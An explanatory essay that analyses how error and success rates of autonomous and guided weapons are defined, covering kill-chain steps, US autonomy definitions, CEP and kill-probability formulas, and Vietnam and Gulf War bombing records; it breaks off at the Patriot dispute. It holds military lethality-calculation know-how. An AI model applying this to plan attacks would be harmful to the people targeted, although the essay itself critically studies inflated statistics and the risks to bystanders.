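# Delegating parts of lethal and hazardous decisions to machines: effects on error rates and responsibility

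## How a hazardous task divides into decisions, and what counts as an error

Landing an aircraft in fog, stopping a car for a pedestrian and attacking a tank each involve a chain of smaller decisions. A person or machine must notice an object, identify it, decide whether to act, carry out the action and check the result. Designers can assign each of these sub-decisions to a person or a machine. Delegation means assigning one to a machine, whether or not a person can overrule it. Armed forces have done this since at least the Second World War. The United States first used the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that located German submarines by sound and steered itself towards them, in May 1943, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. Today a computer cheap enough for a hobbyist's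 drone can recognise and pursue a vehicle. Whether delegation reduces errors depends on which sub-decisions the machine takes over and which errors one counts.

A strike in Ukraine shows a typical division of the work. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, interviewed a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who had attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Radio jamming along the front often cuts the link between pilot and drone before the drone arrives. Drones like Mex's lock on to the target's image in the onboard camera and can then fly on without the link. Mex said he could not have hit the target without this guidance.

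Mex chose what to attack and when to hand over control. The software then steered the drone and kept the same object in view. It also did a small part of the aiming. Mex explained that it had been trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects, so if he set a mark two or three kilometres away from a car during the approach, the software would adjust to the car. This hardly matters with one vehicle in an empty field, but if two vehicles are close together, the adjustment could determine which one the drone strikes. People still judged whether the object really was a tank, and accurate steering could not improve that judgment.

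The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes such a handover in more detail, in an unarmed test by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot moved a square cursor over a black SUV, checked a close-up in a pop-up window, selected "pixel lock" and lifted his hands from the controller. The drone dived at the moving SUV by itself until he took back control at the last moment. When he turned the camera towards the van he was sitting in, the option to lock appeared for the van too. The software could follow a vehicle however it moved, but the pilot had to tell the SUV from his own van.

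### The kill chain and the errors at each step

Military planners call the sequence of an attack the kill chain. The usual American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Another strike in the same New York Times story, on the occupied village of Borysivka near the Russian border, illustrates these steps well.

Finding means noticing that something is there. At Borysivka, a surveillance drone spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses. Two kinds of error are possible at this step. A missed detection is a failure to recognise a real target or danger, as would have happened if nobody had noticed the team. A false alarm means treating something as a target or danger when it is not, for instance if the people in the warehouses had been villagers looking for shelter.

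Fixing an object means establishing where it is and what it is. The navigator, Bober, checked the drone's imagery and then a digital map, and agreed with the pilot, Lipa, that they had the right building. A crew can raise a false alarm at this step too, by mistaking a tractor for a tank. It can also identify the object correctly but get its position wrong.

Tracking means following the object while it or the drone moves. The tracker may lose the object or switch to another that looks like it. NORDA's test made tracking easy because it took place in daylight and at low speed, with a clear line of sight and only one vehicle, so the tracker had no other vehicle to switch to.

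The target step covers the decision to attack and the choice of weapon and aim point. A crew can make a sound decision to attack and have the right tank in view, but still aim at thick armour or a protective cage instead of the weak places, which are the exhaust grates and the join between turret and hull.

The next step is the shot, where the error is a miss. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones that another pilot sent at the Borysivka warehouses. Lipa's drone was a Bumblebee, a model from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He toggled a switch, and although the drone lost its link on the way down, it flew on and exploded against an outside wall. This counts as a hit, but a hit can still have no effect if the warhead fails, a cage absorbs the blast or the soldiers are at the other end of the building.

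Assessment means checking what the attack achieved. Another drone filmed the explosion, which confirmed the hit, but it remained unclear whether the explosion had harmed any soldiers. Lipa concluded that the team would now move. If a crew wrongly reports a gun as destroyed, the gun goes on firing, and if it wrongly reports a wreck as a working gun, somebody wastes more drones on it.

The harm an error does depends on what happened earlier in the chain. A miss wastes a drone if the target was correctly identified, but after a false alarm it may save whoever was in the misidentified car. Better guidance removes that accidental protection. If a new guidance system doubles the share of shots that hit, and nothing else changes, it doubles the number of both right and wrong objects hit.

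### Stages of automation and positions in the loop

The kill chain sorts sub-decisions by their place in the attack, while researchers on automation often sort them by the kind of work involved. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four classes of function that a machine can take over. Information acquisition is gathering raw data, as when a camera scans a field. Information analysis turns the data into a judgment about the world, such as "this shape is a vehicle". Decision and action selection is choosing what to do, and action implementation is carrying out that choice, here by flying into the target.

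Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper sets out a ten-level scale for the choice of action. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. In Mex's drone, the last stage was highly automated and the second was partly automated, but the choice to attack had very little automation. Calling it "an autonomous drone" or "a piloted drone" would hide most of these differences.

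Machines have been taking on more of the analysis stage. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still listed identifying a target among the tasks for which drones needed an operator. By the end of that year, The New York Times reported, the Ukrainian company X-Drone had trained software to search for and identify a stationary target, such as an oil tank, and hit it with no pilot at the controls. Technicians who worked with such weapons told the newspaper that the weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

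Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A pilot who no longer steers the drone must decide when to hand over control, check that the lock is on the intended object, and decide whether to take back control while the link lasts. The pilot can err at each of these steps, none of which existed when the pilot flew the drone all the way.

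Public debate mostly uses coarser terms based on a decision "loop". A human in the loop approves each action. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. These terms roughly correspond to levels 5, 6 and 10 of the scale, respectively.

A human in the loop can lose control of a strike after approving the target. A minute after Lipa and Bober approved theirs, they could not have called the drone back if a child had walked into the yard. The approval can also be quick. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* follows the on-screen messages from one Ukrainian drone. After several losses of signal, a status message at 56 seconds shows that the drone is awaiting target confirmation, and by one minute and two seconds it has locked on. The pilot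 may have studied the target for longer than those six seconds.

### Who selects the target: the US definitions

The most widely cited official definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 2023 text counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research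 Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the semi-autonomous category to a human in the loop, the supervised one to a human on the loop, and full autonomy to a human out of the loop. It adds that the definitions rest on the operator's role and have little to do with the weapon's sophistication.

The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, provided the operator still decides which targets to select. The category includes homing missiles that lock on after launch. Crews using these missiles rely on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's field of search when it switches on, but they cannot guarantee that the missile will strike only those targets.

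When an operator selects a "specific target group", one choice covers several targets. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example, and rules out a general class such as a model of tank. CNAS describes the CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that the US used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each one finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself. The Pentagon counts this as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones now search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander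 selected.

The same hardware can be used as an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator must still make the final decision on each target, so forces reportedly use the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon.

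A Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 seems to have been clearly autonomous. Investigators told reporters that operators had sent a small drone towards the general area of a petrol station, where it picked its own target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained on. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the dead were civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. If the investigators are right, the software found, selected and struck the kind of object it was built to strike, so a tally of hits would count the strike as a success.

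None of these categories implies a particular error rate. An operator can select the wrong vehicle for a semi-autonomous weapon to hit, and an autonomous weapon may be very reliable where the intended target is the only object it could hit.

### What an error rate is a rate of

At Borysivka, three drones flew and one struck the building. The success rate was one in three per shot, but one in one per engagement, where an engagement is an attack on one target with one or more shots. If success is counted by soldiers known to have been harmed, the rate was zero. All three figures are correct, so a success rate is almost uninformative without both its denominator and a definition of success.

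An invented unit illustrates the spread. It launches 100 drones in 50 hours of flying. Jamming and faults bring down 40 before the pilots can lock on to anything. The pilots lock on to an object with each of the other 60, and 48 of those drones strike that object. Six of the 48 objects struck are not real targets. The strikes put 21 of the 42 real targets out of action.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
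|---|---|---|
| Hits per lock-on | 48 of 60 | 80% |
| Hits per drone launched | 48 of 100 | 48% |
| Real targets put out of action per drone launched | 21 of 100 | 21% |
| Wrong objects among those hit | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |
| Wrong objects hit per flying hour | 6 in 50 hours | about one every 8 hours |

A manufacturer would advertise the first line, a quartermaster would use the third for planning, and people living near the front would care most about the last two.

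Published figures for real drones seldom include enough detail to place them in such a table. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, that most units flying piloted attack drones had seen their strike rate fall to between 30% and 50%, with new pilots as low as 10%. The official predicted a rate of about 80% for AI-operated drones. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes targeting software, told The Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed a rise from 20% to 80%. If the 20% is per launch and the 80% is per lock-on, part of the gain comes from the change of denominator. DroneXL (2026) put a 70% "kill rate" in a headline about Schmidt's drones and "hit rates" of over 70% in the text, but a hit and a kill are different events, as the wall at Borysivka shows.

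Some figures count hits without counting attempts, so they don't give an error rate. In September 2026, Brave1, a Ukrainian state-backed defence technology cluster, announced that successful hits with AI guidance had grown tenfold since the start of the year, according to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), a Czech report. If units also launched ten times as many such drones, the hit rate did not change. The same report states that six of seven manufacturers passed a test in which drones had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres and finish the attack alone. Because this result counts manufacturers, it can't be used to work out how often a drone misses.

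False-alarm rates in identification need particular care because they can be measured as a share of the civilian objects examined or of everything flagged. Suppose software examines 1,000 civilian vehicles and 50 military ones, and flags all the military vehicles and 50 of the civilian ones. It has wrongly flagged 5% of the civilian vehicles, but half of the vehicles it flagged are civilian. For a system that keeps watch continuously, such as an air-defence radar, false alarms per hour may be a more useful measure, because the crew can then see how often to expect one.

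Errors should not be added together, because their consequences differ so much. A miss in an open field wastes a drone. A missed detection aboard a warship may lead to the loss of the ship, and a false alarm there may lead to the shooting down of an airliner. The consequences depend as much on the setting as on the type of error. CNAS compares two American weapons that both chose their own targets. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, detected enemy submarines by sound and released a torpedo at them. It carried very little risk of hitting anything else, because there was nothing civilian at that depth and the crews of friendly submarines knew to keep away. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, searched for missile launchers on land. It could search 62 square miles at its full range of about 70 miles, and a larger area at shorter range. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because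 its leaders thought the risk of attacking an unintended target was too high.

Someone has to decide how to weigh such errors against each other, and the 2023 directive does so openly, though vaguely. It calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

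## Hit probability and kill probability

Methods for calculating weapon errors are most developed for the last part of the kill chain, after somebody has chosen a target. The two main quantities are hit probability and kill probability. Hit probability (P_h) is the chance that a shot strikes the target or lands within a stated distance of the aim point. Kill probability (P_k) is the chance that a shot puts the target out of action, under a stated definition of that term. Neither quantity accounts for errors in choosing the target.

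### From launch to kill

For a shot to kill by striking, the weapon must work, it must hit, and the hit must do enough damage. Suppose a unit fires 1,000 shots and 90% of the weapons work, which leaves 900. If 94% of those hit, there are about 844 hits. If half the hits kill, there are about 422 kills, or 42% of the shots fired. In general:

P_k = reliability × P_h × P(kill given hit)

Each factor is the share of weapons that succeed at one step, out of those that succeeded at the step before. P_h here is the share of working weapons that hit, so multiplying the figure for hits per launch, 84%, by the reliability would count the faulty weapons twice. Chircop and Kachoyan (2018), in *Damage accumulation and probability of kill for gun and target engagements*, call the likelihood of hitting a target "susceptibility" and the chance of a kill given a hit "vulnerability".

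The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. With a reliability of 0.9 and a 0.5 chance of a kill given a hit, perfect aim would raise P_k only from 42% to 45%. Raising it further would require a more reliable weapon or more damaging hits.

### Hit probability and circular error

The usual formula for P_h starts from many shots aimed at one point on flat ground. Each shot lands some distance long or short and some distance left or right. The formula assumes that these two errors are independent and that both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves centred on the aim point, with the same standard deviation, σ. The chance that a shot lands farther than a distance r from the aim point is then exp(−r²/2σ²).

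The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius around the aim point within which half the shots land. Setting the expression above to one half gives a CEP of about 1.18σ. With CEP in place of σ, the chance of landing beyond r becomes 0.5^((r/CEP)²). For a round target of radius R, centred on the aim point, this gives the formula that Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, sets out for students at the US Naval Postgraduate School:

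P_h = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Under these assumptions, half the shots land within one CEP of the aim point, 44% between one and two CEPs, and 6% between two and three. About one in 500 lands farther away. The table applies the formula to a target with a radius of 10 metres and gives P_k for the same reliability and chance of a kill given a hit as before.

| CEP | P_h | P_k |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.7% | 0.3% |
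| 50 m | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 10 m | 50% | 22.5% |
| 5 m | 94% | 42% |
| 2.5 m | over 99.9% | 45% |

When the scatter is much wider than the target, halving the CEP makes a hit almost four times as likely, because the same number of shots land in a quarter of the area. Once the CEP is well below the target's radius, reducing it further barely raises the chance of a hit.

Washburn notes that people apply the formula where it is at best approximate, for example where shots scatter much more along the line of fire than across it. The formula also fails if the shots centre on a point beside the target.

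### What counts as a kill

A hit can leave a vehicle unable to move (a mobility kill), unable to fire (a firepower kill), both, or beyond repair (a catastrophic kill). *Vulnerability/Lethality Simulation Enhancements*, by Hauck, Hudson and colleagues, describes how American tank gunnery simulators of the 1990s determined the damage from each hit. The simulator looked up the chances of each kind of kill, which depended on the weapon, the range, the angle and the part of the vehicle struck. It then drew a random number to select the result.

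The definition of a kill can change P_k several-fold. In an invented example of 100 hits on a vehicle, 10 destroy it, 15 leave it repairable but unable to move or fire, 25 only stop it moving, 10 only stop it firing, and 40 have none of these effects. The table uses a reliability of 0.9 and a P_h of 94%, as above.

| Meaning of "kill" | Hits that count, out of 100 | P_k |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 10 | 8% |
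| Unable to fire | 35 | 30% |
| Unable to move | 50 | 42% |
| Unable to do at least one of these | 60 | 51% |

For this vehicle, a P_k of 42% is therefore correct only if the commander wants to stop it moving. Aircraft raise the same problem. *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability* (Bryant, 2021) distinguishes an attrition kill, which permanently destroys the aircraft, from a mission kill, which stops it from completing its mission but does not destroy it. A mission kill may be enough for the people a bomber was sent to attack.

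Klopcic (1999) explains in *The Vulnerability/Lethality Taxonomy as a General Analytical Procedure*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that the traditional mobility and firepower kill probabilities published for ground vehicles are indicators of usefulness rather than pure probabilities. They include weights for how serious a loss is and how likely the crew is to need the missing ability, so a mobility figure of 0.5 does not mean that half the vehicles are expected to be immobilized.

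In these figures, "kill" also refers to the vehicle, not the people inside. Hauck and colleagues point out that a driver casualty might be the cause of a simulated mobility kill, and that the simulator did not tell the crew this. US Army analysts tried replacing the single number with a separate damage state for each of six subsystems (mobility, firepower, target acquisition, communications, ammunition and crew), which allowed 75,600 combinations. In their simulated battles, fewer vehicles were complete losses and more were partial ones, but the battles ended in much the same way. On that evidence, a single kill number is adequate for predicting who wins but a poor guide to what happened to a particular vehicle or its crew.

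Even in a controlled test, people can disagree about whether a hit was a kill. Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, describes an American interceptor that was supposed to destroy a dummy warhead by colliding with it, but struck it a glancing blow. The Pentagon's head of operational testing scored this as "a hit, but not a kill". The Missile Defense Agency counted it as a success, so its tally was nine out of 17, while Grego's was eight. With so few tests, chance adds more uncertainty than the disputed result does. Even if all 17 tests had been alike, eight successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 72% for the true success rate.

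### Killing without a hit

An explosive weapon can disable a truck without hitting it, because blast and fragments do damage from some metres away, but the chance of a kill falls with distance. A damage function gives that chance for each distance between the target and the burst. To find P_k, analysts average the damage function over all the places where the shot might land, weighted by how likely each one is.

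The simplest version is the "cookie cutter", which kills everything inside a fixed lethal radius and nothing outside it. P_k then follows the same formula as P_h above, with R now standing for the lethal radius. A more gradual version follows a bell curve with a width, b. A target at distance b from the burst has a 61% chance of dying, one at twice that distance 14%, and one at three times the distance 1%. Washburn gives the average for this version too. For a weapon that works, and for a target at distance d from the aim point, it comes to:

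P_k = b²/(b² + σ²) × exp(−d²/(2(b² + σ²)))

If the aim point is on the target, d is zero and only the first fraction remains. Suppose the target has a radius of 2 metres, the CEP is 10 metres (so σ is about 8.5 metres) and b is also 10 metres. The chance of a direct hit is only 2.7%, but P_k is 58%. Multiplying P_h by the chance of a kill given a hit would leave out nearly all of these kills, because near misses cause them. Some analysts avoid the problem by widening the meaning of "hit". In the glossary to the National Research Council's *Future Air Force Needs for Survivability* (2006), a hit can come from a proximity fuze, which sets off the warhead when it is close enough to the target.

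The formula also applies to anyone else near the target. The next table adds a bystander 10 metres from the target and assumes, for simplicity, that the bystander is as easy to kill as the target. Each figure is for one shot aimed at the target.

| Weapon | Chance of killing the target | Chance of killing the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| CEP 10 m, b = 10 m | 58% | 43% |
| CEP 1 m, b = 10 m | 99% | 60% |
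| CEP 1 m, b = 3 m | 93% | 0.5% |

Better guidance with the same warhead makes each shot more dangerous to this bystander, because the bursts cluster around a point 10 metres away. The bystander becomes much safer only when the weapon's user uses some of the extra accuracy to make do with a smaller warhead. Firing fewer shots per target would also help, but in this example much less than using a smaller warhead.

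The closest approach is not always the best one for the attacker, because damage depends on more than distance. In *Kill-Probability-Maximization Guidance*, Mudrik and Oshman (2026) had a simulated interceptor maximise its kill probability instead of minimising its miss distance, which raised that probability substantially.

### Why CEP misleads for guided weapons

A guided weapon corrects its course after launch and lands very close to the aim point when the guidance works, but it may land far away if the guidance fails, for instance because of a fault or a lost signal. Its errors therefore tend to fall into two groups, which a single bell curve cannot describe.

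Suppose that 85% of rounds guide correctly and have a CEP of 3 metres, while the other 15% fail and land far away. The overall CEP is the radius that contains half of all rounds, including the failures. Because the failures land outside this radius, it must contain 50/85, or 59%, of the rounds that guided correctly, which makes it 3.4 metres. The 15% failure rate therefore adds only 40 centimetres to the CEP.

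Putting 3.4 metres into the formula for P_h gives a 99.8% chance of landing within 10 metres, but the true figure is 85%. The formula predicts that about one round in 400 will land farther away, when about 60 do. Even if 40% of the rounds failed, the CEP would be only 4.8 metres. CEP is a median, so it changes little until the share of stray rounds approaches half, and it doesn't measure how far they land from the target, although they are the only danger to people living some distance away.

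In *Statistical Analysis of Touchdown Error for Self-Guided Aerial Payload Delivery Systems*, Yakimenko (2013) notes that the standard formula assumes that errors in the two directions are unrelated, normally distributed and equally large, and that they centre on the aim point. He remarks that people seldom test these assumptions, because the tests would show that circular error probable (CEP) is inappropriate. Precision-guided munitions, in particular, produce too many close misses to fit a normal curve.

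His own data come from cargo parachutes that steer themselves towards a landing point, much as guided weapons steer towards a target. In one set of 19 drops, three landed far from the rest, probably because of torn or twisted control lines or faulty steering software. Removing those three cut the standard deviation from 953 to 297 metres in one direction and from 1,579 to 377 metres in the other. The remaining 16 passed a test for normality and gave a CEP of 374 metres. At the large demonstrations he studied between 2001 and 2009, such outliers fell from 38% of drops to about 25%.

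Setting the outliers aside is reasonable when the aim is to learn how well the steering works, provided the report also gives their number. Otherwise someone on the ground might take 374 metres as a guide to where the next crate will land. Yakimenko warns that discarding more and more outliers can make a system look more effective while reducing its suitability for use.

One remedy is to publish the radius that contains 90% of the shots alongside the CEP, as two engineers at the arms manufacturer Raytheon recommend in their presentation *Characterizing Precision with Radial Miss Distance* (Peoble and Tulloh, 2012). If the shots follow a single bell curve, the second figure adds no information, because it is always 1.8 times the CEP. In the invented example, a CEP of 3.4 metres would imply a 90% radius of about 6 metres, but the true 90% radius is much larger because 15% of the rounds land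 far away. A weapon that fails 8% of the time would still pass this check, so the failure rate needs to be stated too.

### Several shots at one target

If one shot kills with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the shots are independent, meaning that the failure of one leaves the chances of the others unchanged, two shots both fail with probability (1 − p)², and n shots all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The target dies unless every shot fails, so:

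P(at least one kill) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each shot has a 42% chance of killing the target, independently of the others, the chance of a kill is 66% with two shots, 80% with three and 89% with four. Under that assumption, even a mediocre weapon could reach any kill probability below 100% if its user fired enough shots.

That conclusion depends on the shots being independent. *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016), which discusses missile defence, stresses that the underlying binomial formula holds only if every shot has the same chance of success and the shots do not affect one another. Real shots often break both conditions. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) gives the example of a first interceptor that knocks a missile off course without destroying it, which may make the missile easier or harder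 for the next interceptor to stop.

The formula is further off when shots share a cause of failure. Suppose that a crew has the target's position right in 80% of its engagements. Each shot has a 50% chance of a kill if the position is right and no chance if it is wrong, so a single shot has a 40% chance overall. An analyst who put 40% into the formula would predict a kill probability of 87% for four shots and 99.4% for ten. The true figures are 75% and just under 80%. No number of shots can raise the result above 80%, because in the other 20% of engagements every shot goes to the same wrong place.

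Wilkening builds this ceiling into his model of missile defence by adding a factor in front of the formula:

P(at least one kill) = P(no shared failure) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

Here p is the chance that a shot succeeds when there is no shared failure. His examples of shared failures include losing track of a warhead, mistaking it for a decoy and failing to pass the tracking data to the interceptors. If the defenders mistake a warhead for a decoy, they don't fire at it, so having more interceptors doesn't help.

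Shared failures can be hard to find in tests. Grego describes a 2010 interceptor test that failed because a small part, a lockwire, was left out during manufacture. This looked like an isolated lapse in quality control, but a near-repeat of the test then failed because vibration from the thrusters upset the guidance system. That was a design flaw common to every interceptor of that version, and the missing lockwire had hidden it in the first test. Grego adds that an interceptor has no single kill probability, because it varies with the geometry of the interception, the time of day, and any debris or decoys. The gap between expected performance and performance in combat can also be wide. According to Wilkening, designers of new interceptors in the late 1990s expected a kill probability of 80% to 85% per shot, while the Patriot apparently achieved 9% to 25%, or less, in the 1991 Gulf War.

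When the shared error is a wrong aim point, greater accuracy can reduce the chance of killing the target. Washburn distinguishes dispersion, which differs from shot to shot, from bias, which all the shots share, such as a misaligned sight or a mistake about where the target is. With a bell-curve damage function with a width of 5 metres and an aim point 20 metres from the real target, ten shots with a CEP of 15 metres have a 37% chance of killing the target, because some may stray onto it by luck. If the CEP is 3 metres, the chance falls to about 1%, and nearly all the shots land within 9 metres of the wrong aim point, where they can hit other people or objects.

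A crew can exceed the ceiling by checking where each shot lands before firing the next. In the earlier example, the position was right in 80% of engagements, and four shots had a 75% chance of a kill. If an observer always notices when the first shot has gone to the wrong place and corrects the other three, that chance rises to 92.5%. This works only for errors that the observer can see.

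## Guided and unguided weapons in use: what the records show

Once a pilot has released an unguided bomb, nobody can correct its course. A laser-guided bomb steers itself towards a spot of laser light that a crew member keeps on the target until impact. People still choose the target and aim the laser at it, so the bomb takes over only the steering. The United States used both kinds in Vietnam and again against Iraq in 1991, and the records of those wars allow rough comparisons.

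### Laser-guided bombs over Vietnam

*Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) reports that F-105 crews dive-bombing heavily defended targets in North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 had a CEP of about 150 metres with 750-pound bombs. Even a 2,000-pound bomb has a lethal radius of only 5 to 6 metres against most targets, and at that CEP the usual formula puts about one bomb in 900 within 6 metres of the aim point.

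The US Air Force first tried laser-guided bombs in combat between May and August 1968. Crews released 76, and more than half scored direct hits. In 1969 they released 1,601 of the 2,000-pound version, and 61% hit directly. About 15% of the bombs, some 240, failed to guide. The average distance from the aim point, 2.9 metres, excludes these failures.

At face value, these rates mean that a laser-guided bomb was more than 500 times as likely as a dive-bomber's to land close enough. The true advantage was probably smaller, because the crews worked under different conditions. The 1968 trial took place in the southernmost part of North Vietnam, away from the heavily defended Red River valley, and by 1969 President Johnson had halted all bombing of the North. For the 1972 campaign, Watts cites an estimated 100-fold gain in accuracy and effectiveness, after allowing for bombs that failed.

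The Thanh Hoa bridge became the standard example of the difference between guided and unguided bombs. It carried road and rail traffic over the Song Ma river about 70 miles south of Hanoi, and most supplies going south from the capital crossed it. The United States first attacked it in force on 3 April 1965 and flew some 870 sorties against it over the next three years, losing eleven planes without bringing down a span. On 13 May 1972, 14 F-4 fighter-bombers attacked it with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 unguided ones. The bombs knocked one span off its support, and no train crossed for the rest of the year.

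Comparing 870 sorties with 14 overstates what guidance achieved. The aircraft that dropped laser-guided bombs in 1972 relied on many others to escort them and suppress the air defences. Their bombs were also heavy, at 2,000 or 3,000 pounds each. In the 1960s, two guided weapons without large warheads, the Bullpup missile and the television-guided Walleye bomb, had failed to drop a span of the Thanh Hoa bridge. Watts blames the Bullpup's tiny warhead and the Walleye's warhead and accuracy. On 27 April 1972, cloud prevented crews from using laser-guided bombs, and the five television-guided bombs they dropped instead closed the bridge without bringing it down.

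Even the success in May was partial, because the North Vietnamese soon had trucks crossing again and American crews had to return several times to keep the bridge shut.

Accuracy also changed which targets commanders were willing to attack. On 10 June 1972, crews destroyed the three generators of the Lang Chi hydroelectric plant without breaching the earth dam on which they stood. Watts argues that laser-guided bombs allowed attacks on targets that the rules protecting civilians had previously ruled out. Each attack may therefore become safer for people nearby while the number of attacks near them rises, and we can't tell from a hit rate which effect is larger.

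### The 1991 air campaign and "one target, one bomb"

After Vietnam, many in the US Air Force favoured having a computer help pilots aim unguided bombs over using guided ones. The computer in the F-16 fighter worked out where a bomb would land and showed the pilot the spot, but it could not correct the bomb's path after release. F-16 pilots did so well on practice ranges that many officers expected unguided bombs to be nearly as effective as guided ones and considerably cheaper.

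Over Iraq in 1991, pilots released their bombs from much higher, to stay out of reach of guns and small missiles. Watts calculates that the same aiming error puts a bomb about 8 metres off target when it is released from 1,100 metres and 39 metres off from 5,500 metres, not counting wind. Many small targets survived misses of that size.

A laser-guided bomb could correct such errors as long as somebody kept the laser on the target. On the second day of the war, F-117 stealth aircraft released 42 laser-guided bombs, and 22 missed because of the weather. The crew's part of the work could also fail. In the first months of the Afghan war in 2001, about half the laser-guided bombs that US Navy aircraft dropped on air-defence targets missed. Watts gives two main reasons. The crews had trained little with these bombs, and one of their aircraft, the F/A-18C, had an unreliable laser pod that the pilot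 had to keep on the aim point by hand. Equipment on the Air Force's F-111Fs and F-117s had done that tracking automatically in 1991.

*Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, examines mission records for 20 targets that crews attacked with the most advanced laser-guided bombs. The targets included bunkers, bridges and an aircraft shelter, and each had a single aim point. Crews dropped at least two bombs on each target and four on average, and three of the targets received eight or more. These records contradict the slogan "one target, one bomb", which Texas Instruments, a manufacturer of the bombs, used in its advertising, and the similar impression that television footage gave in 1991.

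Despite these counts, P_h may have been high and the chance that a hit destroyed the target modest. GAO could not tell whether the first bomb had already done enough damage. The Pentagon replied that hardened shelters, bunkers and bridges typically need more than one bomb even after a direct hit, and GAO agreed. If each bomb had an independent 50% chance of destroying a bunker, a planner would need four to be at least 90% sure of destroying it.

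GAO found that aircraft had delivered an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones to each target that analysts rated as fully successful, meaning that it needed no further strike. The total equals the weight of 55 bombs of 2,000 pounds each. However, a single "target" could be a whole airfield with many aim points, so the average is a poor guide to how many bombs each aim point needed. Targets that still required another strike had received slightly less guided tonnage (9.4 tons) and more unguided tonnage (54 tons). This could mean that guided bombs worked better, or that crews kept going back to targets that had survived.

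Unguided bombs could also succeed. F-16s attacked 34 strategic targets with only 2,000-pound unguided bombs, and analysts rated 18 of the targets as destroyed.

Sources disagree on how often the guided bombs hit. The Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor reported that 80% of the F-117's bombs hit. GAO put the figure between 41% and 60%, because many of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records. Watts, who had worked on the official Gulf War Air Power Survey, objects that GAO largely discounted pilots' claims where the paperwork or cockpit video was poor. He gives GAO's lower figure as 55% and argues that even this rate would have transformed air warfare. Because a missing video does not prove a miss, the low end of GAO's range is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

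GAO's comparison of two aircraft shows that hit rates depend on whether they are counted per strike or per bomb. On 49 targets that both types attacked, the reported hit rate was 85% of strikes for F-111Fs and 80% for F-117s. The F-111Fs dropped about two bombs per strike, while the F-117s mostly dropped one, and the F-111F wing recorded a hit if at least one bomb struck the target. If every F-111F strike had used two bombs, each with the same independent chance of hitting, a rate of 85% per strike would correspond to 61% per bomb.

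GAO's findings angered supporters of the Air Force. In *GAO Launches a Dud*, Air & Space Forces Magazine complained that an earlier summary of the evaluation had "planted the impression" that precision weapons performed no better than older and cheaper ones. But the conclusion the magazine quoted was only that the data "did not validate the purported efficiency or effectiveness of guided munitions, without qualification". That is fair on the evidence above, because guided bombs hit far more often but needed clear air, a steady laser and, against hard targets, several attempts.

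### The Patriot dispute: interceptions and surviving warheads

The same war produced a sharper dispute about the Patriot, an air-defence missile that the US Army had adapted to stop short-range ballistic missiles. Crews in Saudi Arabia and Israel fired Patriots at Scud missiles launched from Iraq. A Patriot's fuze is supposed to set off its warhead close to the target and spray the target with metal pellets, so an "interception" could destroy the Scud's warhead or leave it intact and still falling towards a city.

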